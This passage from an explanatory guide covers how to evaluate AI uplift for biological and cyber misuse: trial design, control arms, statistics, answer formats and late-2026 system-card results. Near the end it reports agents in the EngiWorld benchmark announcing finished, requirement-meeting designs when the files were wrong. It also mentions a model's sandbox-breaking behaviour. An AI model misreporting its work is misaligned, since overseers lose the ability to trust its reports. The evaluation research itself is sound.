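A trial can also cover more than one model, because most of its costs are fixed. But if everyone can use every model, evaluators cannot tell which one helped. Giving each model its own group makes the groups smaller, so a real effect is harder to detect. For example, 153 people can be split into two groups of about 76 or three groups of 51.

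The formats differ more clearly in speed. The trial's laboratory phase alone lasted eight weeks, and developers released four new frontier models during that time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such studies can take months to plan and run. By contrast, SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. An eight-week trial that began on October 26 would have ended more than a month after the release.

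### Periodic trials to check the benchmarks

Righetti proposes running trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year, and using them to validate the benchmarks that developers run at each release. Evaluators would measure how much the strongest available models help participants, and run the benchmarks on the same models. They could then compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of the models in the trial. If the new model scores about the same as one that gave novices no significant help, the trial is still relevant, but if it scores far higher, the trial is out of date.

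Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a more formal version, in which a regression predicts the uplift ratio from several benchmark scores. Developers would reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a threshold. But two trials a year would produce only ten uplift figures in five years, too few to estimate the separate effects of many benchmarks. New models would also tend to score above the range covered by earlier trials, where the prediction is least reliable. Until there are many more trials, a simple comparison with the last model tested seems safer than a regression.

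The proposal also depends on being able to reverse a release. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if the next trial finds more uplift than expected. Righetti accepts a few months of higher risk if misuse is unlikely in that time. The trial has to come before the release if the model is open-weight or if the possible harm before the next trial would be intolerable. Righetti also suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear, which would shorten the time between a model's release and its trial.

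### Inferring one result from the other

A model that performs badly alone can still help people who can supply what it lacks. Its poor performance is therefore not a safe reason to skip the uplift trial, though evaluators often want to. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed, and the model completes each of the first nine 95% of the time but cannot do the tenth, which requires handling equipment. The model would score 0% on an autonomous test of the whole task. A person who can always do the tenth step, but succeeds at each of the others only half the time, would complete the task alone 0.2% of the time (0.5⁹). If the model does the first nine steps and the person does the tenth, they succeed 63% of the time (0.95⁹).

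Weak results are more reassuring if evaluators score each step separately and find the model no better than the threat actor at any of them. Even then, the model might save the actor time or explain a mistake. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

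Anthropic may omit uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because it expects no change to the risk assessment. This inference is narrower and easier to defend than inferring safety from a low score, because it compares the model with a stronger one whose risks Anthropic has already assessed. The conclusion could still be wrong if the weaker model were better at one critical step or easier for novices to use.

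Strong autonomous performance does not guarantee uplift either. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which describes the trial Righetti helped run, reports that novices with AI were not significantly more likely to complete all three core laboratory tasks. They did show signs of modest improvement on individual tasks. A trial that finds no uplift also does not show that the model is weak, because the participants may have used it badly or the obstacle may have been manual skill.

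Trials of computer-based tasks can give very different results from trials of laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed a control group with internet access, and even experts, on biology tasks that required no laboratory work. The two trials also differed in other ways, so physical work may not explain the whole contrast. Still, neither result could have been safely predicted from the other.

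### Formats in late-2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview included two biological uplift trials, along with expert red-teaming and automated tests. The September card for Mythos 5.1 still lists uplift trials among the methods, but its human-run results on chemical and biological risk come from red-teaming and from an exercise in which teams of specialist and non-specialist biologists all had access to the model. Because the exercise had no control arm, it can compare levels of expertise among people who use AI but cannot measure what the AI added.

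OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 also relies on autonomous tests and expert judgement. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's account of a simulated laboratory in which the model designed and carried out weeks of work without human steering. OpenAI says it has no threshold yet for "concerning uplift" on this test. Setting one would require more than the model's success rate, because uplift also depends on what a user could do without the model.

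In another exercise for the card, two leading pandemic scientists used minimal prompts to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge. They judged the model weak at open-ended brainstorming of threats. The exercise shows what simple prompts can get from the model, but the scientists judged its answers with knowledge that a novice would lack.

In cybersecurity, developers give more prominence to the model's own success rate. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, although it solved none of the 15 hardest challenges in a separate evaluation by Irregular. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, according to Help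 Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

This difference between the fields is partly justified. A user can hand a software task to an agent, and a computer can check the result. The move away from controlled trials is harder to defend in biology, because Anthropic's policy bases its threshold for known weapons on how much a model helps people with a basic technical background. An expert's rating and a model's test score are both indirect evidence of that.

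### A procedure for choosing the format

A builder can work through four questions in order:

1. Who acts? If the threat model involves an AI system acting without a human, an autonomous test is the right format, because there is no user whose uplift anyone could measure. If a person acts, continue.
2. Is an essential part of the task physical? If so, an autonomous test may cover the planning and advice, but only a trial that includes the physical work, or a safe substitute for it, can show whether people succeed.
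3. Can the actor tell whether an attempt succeeded? If the task is digital and success is obvious, the actor can run the agent repeatedly and discard the failures. A high autonomous score is then usually enough to establish the danger, while a low score still leaves open whether a person could help the model past its failures. If success is hard to judge, a trial is necessary to find out whether users can recognise a good answer.
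4. How soon does the decision maker need the answer? If the decision will come before a trial could finish, the builder can use autonomous tests and expert red-teaming, and compare the model with those in the most recent trial. If the release is irreversible and the remaining uncertainty matters, the developer should wait for a new trial.

In the infrastructure example, the inside developer's task is digital and damage to a server is easy to verify, so the builder should start with an autonomous test that gives the model a description of the company's network. If the model moves through the network and causes damage in well over 10% of attempts, the decision maker doesn't need a human uplift trial. If the model repeatedly stops at one obstacle that such a developer could remove, the next test should include developers.

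Laboratory work is physical, and a novice's mistakes may stay hidden for days. An autonomous test could quickly show that the model gives good advice, but the decision maker would still need a trial to learn whether novices can follow that advice. If the model stays on the developer's servers, benchmarks and the latest periodic trial can support a provisional release with strong safeguards. But before the developer publishes the weights, a trial should cover the model or one at least as capable.

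## Designing and running a human uplift trial

Most human uplift trials are randomised controlled trials (RCTs), in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI. This tends to make the groups alike in everything else, so a difference in their results is evidence that the AI caused it. Medical researchers developed the method for treatments that stay the same throughout a study, but an AI model may change during a trial. A person in the control group can also open a chatbot far more easily than a patient on a placebo can obtain the real drug.

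*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) groups the ways a trial can mislead under five principles. Construct validity concerns whether the trial measures the ability it claims to measure, and internal validity concerns whether the AI caused the observed difference. External validity concerns which other people, tasks and settings the result applies to. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the data are strong enough to support the claim, and transparency, repeatability and verification concern whether outsiders can check the work. The document turns these principles into 33 guidelines. Most come from fields with long experience of trials, but the framework as a whole has not yet been pilot-tested.

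In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. The 16 trials the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants, and the interviewees did not expect to publish three of them. Paskov and colleagues describe nine problems and consider only one specific to language models, which is that the model can change during the study without the researchers knowing.

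Three trials published in 2026 made very different choices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial that Righetti helped to run. Zhang and colleagues tested novices on computer-based biology tasks. In July, a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights published *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Their trial asked non-experts to write attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

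| Setting | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Five laboratory tasks | Questions and coding tasks from eight benchmarks | Written plans |
| Participants | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 10 people from mainly non-scientific backgrounds, 47 with science backgrounds and programming experience | 527 people with little training in the field |
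| Control arm | Internet with AI blocked | Internet, with instructions not to use AI | Internet through a traditional search engine |
| AI | Leading models of mid-2025, safety classifiers off | Several 2025 models with safeguards | One unreleased model |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Six hours, plus four more for one group |
| Attempts | Unlimited | One final answer, with interim guesses | One plan, which one group revised |
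| Scoring | Laboratory measurements | Benchmark scoring | Ratings by experts |

### Participants

Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they look for people with similar knowledge. Hong and colleagues accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Half of the participants were studying biological sciences. Gupta and colleagues set both a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge. In biology, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have completed a degree in the field. They reasoned that people below the minimum could not act on a model's advice and people above the maximum would not need it.

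The second half of that argument is weaker than the first. A trained biologist may still need help with an unfamiliar technique, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns teams with expert support. A trial that caps participants' expertise can measure uplift among novices, but a decision maker who worries about skilled groups will need a different trial.

Participants who match an attacker's knowledge can still have different motives. Those in the laboratory trial received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol, which encouraged them to keep attending. Someone planning an attack might work at night, ask a friend or spend money to get past an obstacle. Cost also affects who takes part. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had used law students in a study of legal work because practising lawyers were too expensive.

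Skill with AI matters as much as knowledge of the subject. Another interviewee expected a person who had never used generative AI to gain little from it at first, but to do much better after six months of practice. The guidelines therefore recommend measuring this skill before randomisation and balancing it between the arms. Hong and colleagues randomised people within morning and afternoon groups, for logistical reasons, and collected the baseline surveys at the fifth session. By then one arm had been using the models for several days, which makes the survey a less reliable record of how participants differed at the start.

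### What the control arm may use

The control arm's rules define what "without AI" means. In the laboratory trial, control participants could search the web, watch videos and read discussion forums, but could not post questions or use email and messaging. The researchers blocked AI tools on the laptops and on the network, including the AI summaries in search results. The two arms worked in separate spaces, which reduced the chance that participants with AI would share its answers with the control arm.

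These restrictions make the comparison cleaner but less realistic. A real novice without AI could write to an expert or post a question online. If such help can replace what a model provides, forbidding it in both arms overstates how useful the AI would be outside the laboratory.

Secret use of AI in the control arm has the opposite effect. Suppose the true success rates are 10% without AI and 40% with it, and a fifth of the control arm uses AI as effectively as the AI arm. The control arm then succeeds 16% of the time (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%), and the trial measures an uplift of 24 percentage points instead of 30. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 people in the laboratory trial's control arm admitted occasionally using AI tools, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

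Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. They logged calls to the models on their own platform but could not see what participants did elsewhere. Most of the people answering the written questions were hourly staff who got no reward for a high score, so they had little reason to cheat, but also less reason than a determined attacker to persist with a hard question. Paskov and colleagues identify this as a general trade-off, since a bonus for success can make participants try harder but can also tempt the control arm to break the rules. Their interviewees suggest restricted laptops and an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without losing pay.

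If the AI arm gets a polished workspace and the control arm gets a bare browser, the trial measures the effect of the workspace as well as the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving both arms the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control arm.

### AI versions, safeguards and training

Hong and colleagues gave their AI arm every leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and added new releases as they came out. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Everyone in the arm got each new model at the same time, so the comparison with the control arm is still fair, but the result reflects a changing set of models and cannot be attributed to any one of them.

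Unannounced changes are harder to deal with. One of the interviewees in Paskov and colleagues' study noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests though its name had not changed, and likened a three-month study under such conditions to "comparing apples and oranges". If participants start on different dates, some will use the more permissive version and others the stricter one. If the trial is meant to inform a decision about releasing a particular model, the developer should freeze a version for the whole trial. If it is meant to measure what people can do with whatever is on the market, the researchers should allow updates and record when each one arrived.

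The safeguards determine which risk the trial measures. Hong and colleagues had the safety classifiers switched off, so they cannot have caused the small effect the study found. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place, and 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. Those safeguards dated from early to mid-2025, and developers have since added stronger ones to some models.

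Everyone in the laboratory trial took a four-hour course on using language models before randomisation. The course covered prompting and checking for false answers, and used no examples from the study. Because both arms took it, the course could not by itself create a difference between them. Hong and colleagues suspect that four hours was too short, although participants who used the models more did not do better at the cell culture task. The right amount of training depends on whether the decision maker wants to know what people can do with AI now or what they could do after years of practice. Paskov and colleagues quote an interviewee who thinks that safety studies often confuse these two questions.

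### Time and attempts

Participants who attended every session of the laboratory trial had 156 hours, far more than in most uplift studies, but they did not have all of that time for every task. They had to pass a pipetting test, or spend ten days trying, before they could start anything else. They had to grow cells successfully before they could produce a virus, and the last task opened only at session 23. A low success rate on a later task may therefore reflect a late start as well as the task's difficulty.

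Unlimited attempts suit a threat actor who can fail repeatedly without being caught, but they change what a trial can detect. Suppose each attempt succeeds 20% of the time without AI and 30% with it, and attempts are independent:

| Attempts allowed | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| 5 | 67% | 83% | 16 points |
| 20 | 99% | 99.9% | 1 point |

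With twenty attempts, nearly everybody succeeds, so recording only eventual success would hide the AI's contribution. Researchers who allow unlimited attempts should also record how many attempts each person needed and how long they took. Real participants learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent, but the same problem arises whenever success rates in both arms approach 100%.

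More time can help one arm more than the other. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best answer at regular intervals. Scores in the AI arm rose over time on most benchmarks, while those in the control arm hardly changed, so a shorter limit would have made the uplift look smaller. Interim answers are worth including in any trial of written or computer-based work because they are easy to collect and show what the researchers would have found with a different deadline.

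### Endpoints

An endpoint is the outcome a trial compares across its arms. The guidelines advise choosing in advance one primary endpoint and the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Hong and colleagues chose completion of three tasks: cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. Together, these tasks represent the core of a method for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process.

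An all-or-nothing endpoint closely matches a threat model, because an attacker who completes two of three essential steps has no weapon. But it gives the same score to a participant who failed at the last step and one who never began. Hong and colleagues therefore also recorded success at each task, a milestone within each task, and progress through smaller steps.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* takes the opposite view, arguing that uplift studies should aim for rich description and give up formal hypothesis tests. Description helps to explain a result, but a developer can't use it to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

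Gupta and colleagues set such a threshold before running their trial. They counted uplift as "material" if the AI raised experts' ratings on some measure by at least 10% of the scale and the difference was statistically significant. The uplift had to meet this threshold both for people who wrote a plan with the AI from the start and for people who used it to revise an existing plan. Requiring both results reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real effect. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting an effect and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time.

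### Blinding

Participants know whether they are using a chatbot, so researchers cannot hide which group they are in the way a drug trial can with a placebo. People who expect the AI to help may work harder, and people without it may become discouraged. Gupta and colleagues could still conceal which model they were testing by giving it a false name.

The people who judge the results need not know which arm each participant was in. In the laboratory trial, two couriers collected the samples and put those from both arms together, so the staff who measured them did not know whose they were. The researchers and statisticians did not know who was in which arm until they had written the analysis code.

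Hiding a participant's arm from graders is harder when the outcome is a piece of writing. Gupta and colleagues' facilitators removed remarks such as "the LLM told me" before experts saw the plans. Even without such remarks, an experienced grader could probably guess the arm from the style. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and more often contained step-by-step lists. Researchers can check for this problem by asking graders to guess the arm, and can reduce it by using objective measurements or rewriting every answer in a common format.

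### Pre-registration

Researchers pre-register a trial by publishing their plan before they start, so that readers can tell whether they chose the endpoint in advance or picked the most striking of many results afterwards. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before participants began. They registered a detailed analysis plan after the trial had started, but before anyone knew the results for each arm.

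The researchers still had to change the plan. On the second day they relaxed the pipetting requirement because so few participants had passed. After the laboratory work ended, they lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because the first target was unrealistic given how much material they had supplied. They also switched to a statistical test that works better when successes are rare. Lowering a pass mark after the event would normally be a warning sign, but they did it before they knew which arm would benefit, and they disclosed it.

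Security concerns limit how much researchers can publish about a trial of dangerous capabilities. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that it is often impossible to tell from a model card whether participants had a day or a week. Such details rarely help an attacker. For more sensitive material, the interviewees suggest an advisory board and different levels of access for different readers.

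### Results of the laboratory trial

Four of 77 participants with access to AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of 76 in the control arm (6.6%). Hong and colleagues report a P value of 0.759, which means that if AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about three times in four. The ratio of the AI arm's success rate to the control arm's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

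The AI arm had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059). Those with AI also succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who met the attendance rules, 64 in each arm, the difference in cell culture was larger and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). That comparison is weaker evidence, because participants chose whether to keep attending and the AI could have influenced their choice. The equal numbers in the two arms make a serious distortion less likely but do not rule it out.

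Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. Progress within the tasks also favored the AI arm, where more people reached each of the 22 intermediate steps except the final step of molecular cloning.

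The records of how people used the models help explain the modest effect. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in molecular cloning they often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI therefore were no more likely to order the right materials, though they ordered sooner. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

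### How many participants a trial needs

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. On those assumptions, 75 people per arm would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Subject experts and skilled forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%.

The usual approximation for comparing two success rates, p₁ without AI and p₂ with it, gives the number of people per arm as

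n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

z₁ depends on how strict the test is, and z₂ depends on its power, the chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.842. The table starts from the 6.6% that the control arm achieved. Its last column uses a stricter 0.5% test because *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI.

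| Effect of AI | Success with AI | People per arm, 5% test | People per arm, 0.5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-point rise | 21.6% | 64 | 120 |
| Doubling | 13.2% | About 250 | About 470 |
| Increase by half | 9.9% | About 860 | About 1,620 |

With 76 or 77 people per arm, the laboratory trial could probably have detected a 15-percentage-point rise but not a doubling, which would have been a smaller change. Even an effect as large as the one observed for cell culture would require about 155 people per arm to detect with 80% power. At the same average cost of about $12,400 per participant, a trial with 250 people in each arm would cost roughly $6 million.

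The stricter threshold reduces the risk of reporting an effect that does not exist, but it raises the risk of missing a real one unless the trial also enrolls more participants. In a safety trial, missing a real effect may be the more dangerous error. A developer deciding on a release should therefore look first at the upper end of the confidence interval. If the trial cannot exclude an unacceptable uplift, "no significant difference" is a poor reason for reassurance.

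Researchers can also design the tasks so that the trial needs fewer participants. A larger pilot would show whether almost everyone fails, and measuring how far participants get through the intermediate steps gives more information than recording only whether they pass or fail.

### Results of the computer-based trial

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. After adjustment for differences between participants and questions, accuracy was over 17% with AI and about 5% without it, so it was about three and a half times as high with AI. They summarise this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but that figure compares the odds of a correct answer with and without AI. The odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

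Participants with AI did better than the controls on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for the controls. The exception was a virology task of up to 13 hours, on which they scored 53.4% and the controls 58.2%. The researchers had given all participants the scientific paper that contained the method, which left less for the AI to add. They also accidentally omitted part of the instructions.

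The ten people who answered the written questions alternated between working with AI and without it, so each served as their own comparison, while the 47 with programming experience typically did one long task in one condition. Alternating controls for differences in ability, but people may carry what they learned with AI into the next question without it. The larger weakness is that ten people supplied all the answers on six of the benchmarks. Asking each person many questions makes the estimate for those ten more precise but doesn't show how other novices would do.

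Novices with AI assistance beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The comparison favours the novices, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while novices had up to an hour and a half on several of these tests.

Models working alone often outscored the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and assisted novices 25.3%, so participants must often have rejected or failed to obtain a correct answer. Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The novices' advantage there may come partly from internet access, since a few participants found some of the questions online and the researchers stopped collecting data on that benchmark early.

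### Why the two trials disagree

Both trials ran in 2025 and shared several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better AI is unlikely to explain the gap between their results. Chance probably doesn't explain it either, because the two intervals barely overlap. From a 5% starting point, the lower end of Zhang and colleagues' interval corresponds to multiplying accuracy by about 2.4, while the upper limit of the laboratory trial's pooled estimate is 2.62.

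Physical work is the obvious difference, but it does not neatly explain the results within the laboratory trial. A model cannot use a pipette, and novices may learn to handle cells better from a video than from text. Yet AI helped most with cell culture, which depends on manual technique. It helped little with molecular cloning, where much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right sequences and materials, because the models of the time were unreliable at making those choices.

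How much of the task a participant could hand over to the model probably matters more. In the computer-based trial, a novice could submit the model's answer with little change, and the style of the answers suggests that many did. In the laboratory, the participant had to carry out each instruction, notice when something had gone wrong and recover from it. One mistake could spoil days of work. The three-task endpoint made mistakes even more damaging, and the gap between the trials is narrower when measured by progress through individual steps.

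The participants may have contributed too. Some of Zhang and colleagues' novices had experience testing language models or writing prompts. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience with AI changed its effect, but their trial was so small that it could detect only a large difference. The staff answering written questions without AI may also have given up early, which would exaggerate the uplift.

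A trial could separate these explanations by giving the same people a written question about a laboratory problem and then having them attempt the problem in the laboratory. If AI improved the answers but not the laboratory results, the obstacle would be carrying out the advice. The trial would also need to use current models, because the pooled estimate of 1.42 describes systems from mid-2025, and models have improved too much since then for it to be an upper limit for those now in use.

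### Trials run by developers

Anthropic's trials have been much smaller. A 2024 trial, listed in Gupta and colleagues' comparison of earlier studies, had 30 experts in three groups test Claude 3 and found no significant uplift. A later laboratory trial with eight participants also found no evidence of uplift. A 2025 trial with eight to ten people per condition found uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, uplift in tests on acquiring biological weapons contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 a stricter safety designation.

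In groups this small, one participant can change the ratio substantially. Suppose ten people with AI average 50 points and ten without it average 20, a ratio of 2.5. If one person in the control arm had scored 50 points more, that arm's average would be 25 and the ratio would fall to 2.0. Anthropic could reasonably strengthen safeguards in response to such a result as a precaution, because doing so unnecessarily does less harm than missing a real danger, but the same trial would be weak support for relaxing them.

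Amazon's trial had far more participants. Gupta and colleagues compared people who used the model to write plans with people who had only the internet, and found material uplift only for radiological weapons. The biology results were the least concerning. Experts nevertheless rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% to 69% of the assisted plans, depending on the type of weapon. Amazon added safeguards and retested the model, which then stayed below the thresholds.

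All these ratings are predictions, because nobody could carry out the plans. The second part of the design has a weakness that was easier to avoid. One group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second, but four more hours and a fresh look could have improved the plan without any AI. Another group that revised its plans using only the internet would have shown how much of the change came from the model.

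## Choosing what the model receives and how it must answer

Participants in the uplift trials decided what to send the model. In the largest laboratory trial, roughly 40% of AI users never uploaded an image, so their results reflect what a model could do with a typed account of the problem. In an autonomous test, the builder chooses the input, which may be text, images, audio, video, the contents of a screen or sensor readings. The output may be a multiple-choice answer, free text, code, actions on a computer or robot movements.

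Input and output are separate choices, and each combination tests something different. The table varies both for one laboratory problem, a batch of cells that keeps dying.

| Input | Output | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | Chosen statements | The model recognises the likely cause |
| Photograph | Free text | It notices the cause and can explain it |
| Live video and speech | Spoken instructions | It can follow the work and correct it in time |
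| Readings from an instrument | Code | It can analyse the data |
| The instrument's software on a screen | Clicks and typing | It can operate the instrument |
| Cameras and force sensors | Robot movements | It can do the work |

A model that can list every common cause of cell death may still fail to detect cloudy liquid in a photograph, or detect it and then click the wrong button. The risk also depends on what the model outputs, because a person has to carry out written advice, while a model that controls a robot can carry out the steps itself.

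Six kinds of input and five kinds of output make thirty combinations, probably more than any builder will test. Builders can narrow the list by considering how the threat actor would use the model. A novice at a laboratory bench can use a phone to send photographs and read text. The inside developer in the infrastructure example works at a command line, so a test with text as input and commands as output covers most of what matters.

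### Answer forms and the arithmetic of guessing

Single-choice questions are the easiest to grade, but they reward luck. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions in a test with four options each, and guesses the rest. It gets a quarter of the remaining 40% right by chance, so it scores about 70% (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25). With m options, a score of s corresponds to a true share of

k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

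The formula assumes that a model guesses blindly whenever it does not know the answer, which is rarely true. A model that knows 60% of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on the remaining questions would score 80% on average, and the formula would estimate that it knows 73%.

Multiple selection makes guessing much less likely to succeed. The model sees several statements and must select all the true ones and none of the false ones. Because each statement can be either selected or not, a random guesser has a 1 in 16 chance of answering correctly with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten.

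Under this rule, a single mistake makes the whole question wrong. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently, gets a question with four statements right 66% of the time (0.9⁴) and a question with ten statements right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A model can therefore know a good deal and still score low, and scores are hard to compare between tests with different numbers of statements per question.

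| Answer form | Chance of a lucky success | How graders mark it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice, four options | 1 in 4 | Exact match | The options give clues |
| Multiple selection, 4 to 10 statements | 1 in 16 to 1 in 1,024 | Exact match | One slip loses the question |
| Free response | Usually very small | A person or model compares it with a reference answer | The question needs one clear answer, or a detailed marking guide |
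| Product checked by running it | Usually very small | A program tests the product | The program tests only some properties |

### The same questions with and without options

Options can also help a model do better than blind guessing, because wrong answers often look different from right ones. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It was right 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many fields with ten options per question, where chance would give 10%. On MMMU-Pro, which is meant to test image understanding, it reached 51% without the question or the image. Someone building an evaluation cannot assume that models ignore these clues, though a given model may not use them.

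Chandak and colleagues then gave models the questions alone and had another model compare each free response with the reference answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores fell by more than 20% and the best models reached about 60%. Some small commercial models, including GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rose in the ranking, while several open-weight models dropped.

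Removing the answer options does not always change how models rank. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on one day's news questions with and without options. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the grader, but the ranking was identical. Individual models lost between 11% and 22%, so models with close scores could easily have changed places.

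*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found less stable results for questions about images. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs, Qwen2.5-VL scored about 87% with answer options, ahead of Gemma-3, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OV and Phi-3.5, but 30% without them, behind all four. The five scores without options were within about four percentage points of one another, so the new order means little, but removing the options made the test much less able to distinguish the models. On another benchmark, one model scored higher without options, so a multiple-choice score is usually, but not always, an upper bound on free-response accuracy.

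All three experiments used models that are no longer the best available, so the drop may be larger or smaller now. The reason for the drop still applies, because a list of options always contains the answer.

Answers are harder to grade when the model has no options to choose from. Chandak and colleagues compared automatic graders with a rule-based standard in mathematics. DeepSeek V3's agreement with the standard was 0.98 (1 is perfect agreement) when it had the reference answer, but 0.72 when it had to judge correctness unaided. They also tried showing a model each option separately and asking whether it was right. Accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from free responses, but agreement on individual questions was only 0.43, so two answer formats can produce similar averages while crediting the model for different questions.

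Removing the options did not raise the cost, even including the grader, because the models wrote longer answers when they had options to consider. A bigger obstacle to removing them is that many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options or have several correct answers. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions they examined, and those that remained included a larger share of science and engineering questions.

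Free response is usually the better format for testing a dangerous capability, because an attacker trying to work out why an experiment failed has no list of explanations to choose from. Multiple selection is a reasonable substitute when the answer is too long or varied to compare with a reference answer.

### Products and actions

Checking the product itself can catch errors that a description of it would hide. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents engineering tasks such as designing a part or laying out a circuit board. A program then reopened the files and checked their dimensions, connections and other properties. The two strongest models failed mostly by announcing that they had finished when the files were wrong, which accounted for 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs and 74% of Claude Opus 5's. In one case, the agent's final report said the design met all the requirements,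 although one of the design's mounting holes did not match the circuit board. A grader who had only the report could have recorded a success.

A program can check only what its builder thought to include, and no program can check some properties. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a task in which an agent designs DNA fragments that a laboratory could join into a longer sequence. The company's model Beam passed all four of the program's checks in 23 of 28 completed attempts (82%), but Reflection AI cautions that a pass does not show that the fragments would assemble in a laboratory. The company excluded two other attempts, which ran out of time after the model repeatedly called its tools with incorrect arguments. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to 77%. An attacker with the same tools would have got nothing from either attempt, but whether to count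 them depends on whether using the tools correctly is part of the capability.

Even on multiple-choice questions, a model must give its answer in a form the grading software can read. The instructions for several of Reflection AI's biology tests showed the answer format with a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the sign, and the software treated their clear answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign from every model's answers before grading them. Otherwise, the scores would have depended partly on how literally a model copied the template.

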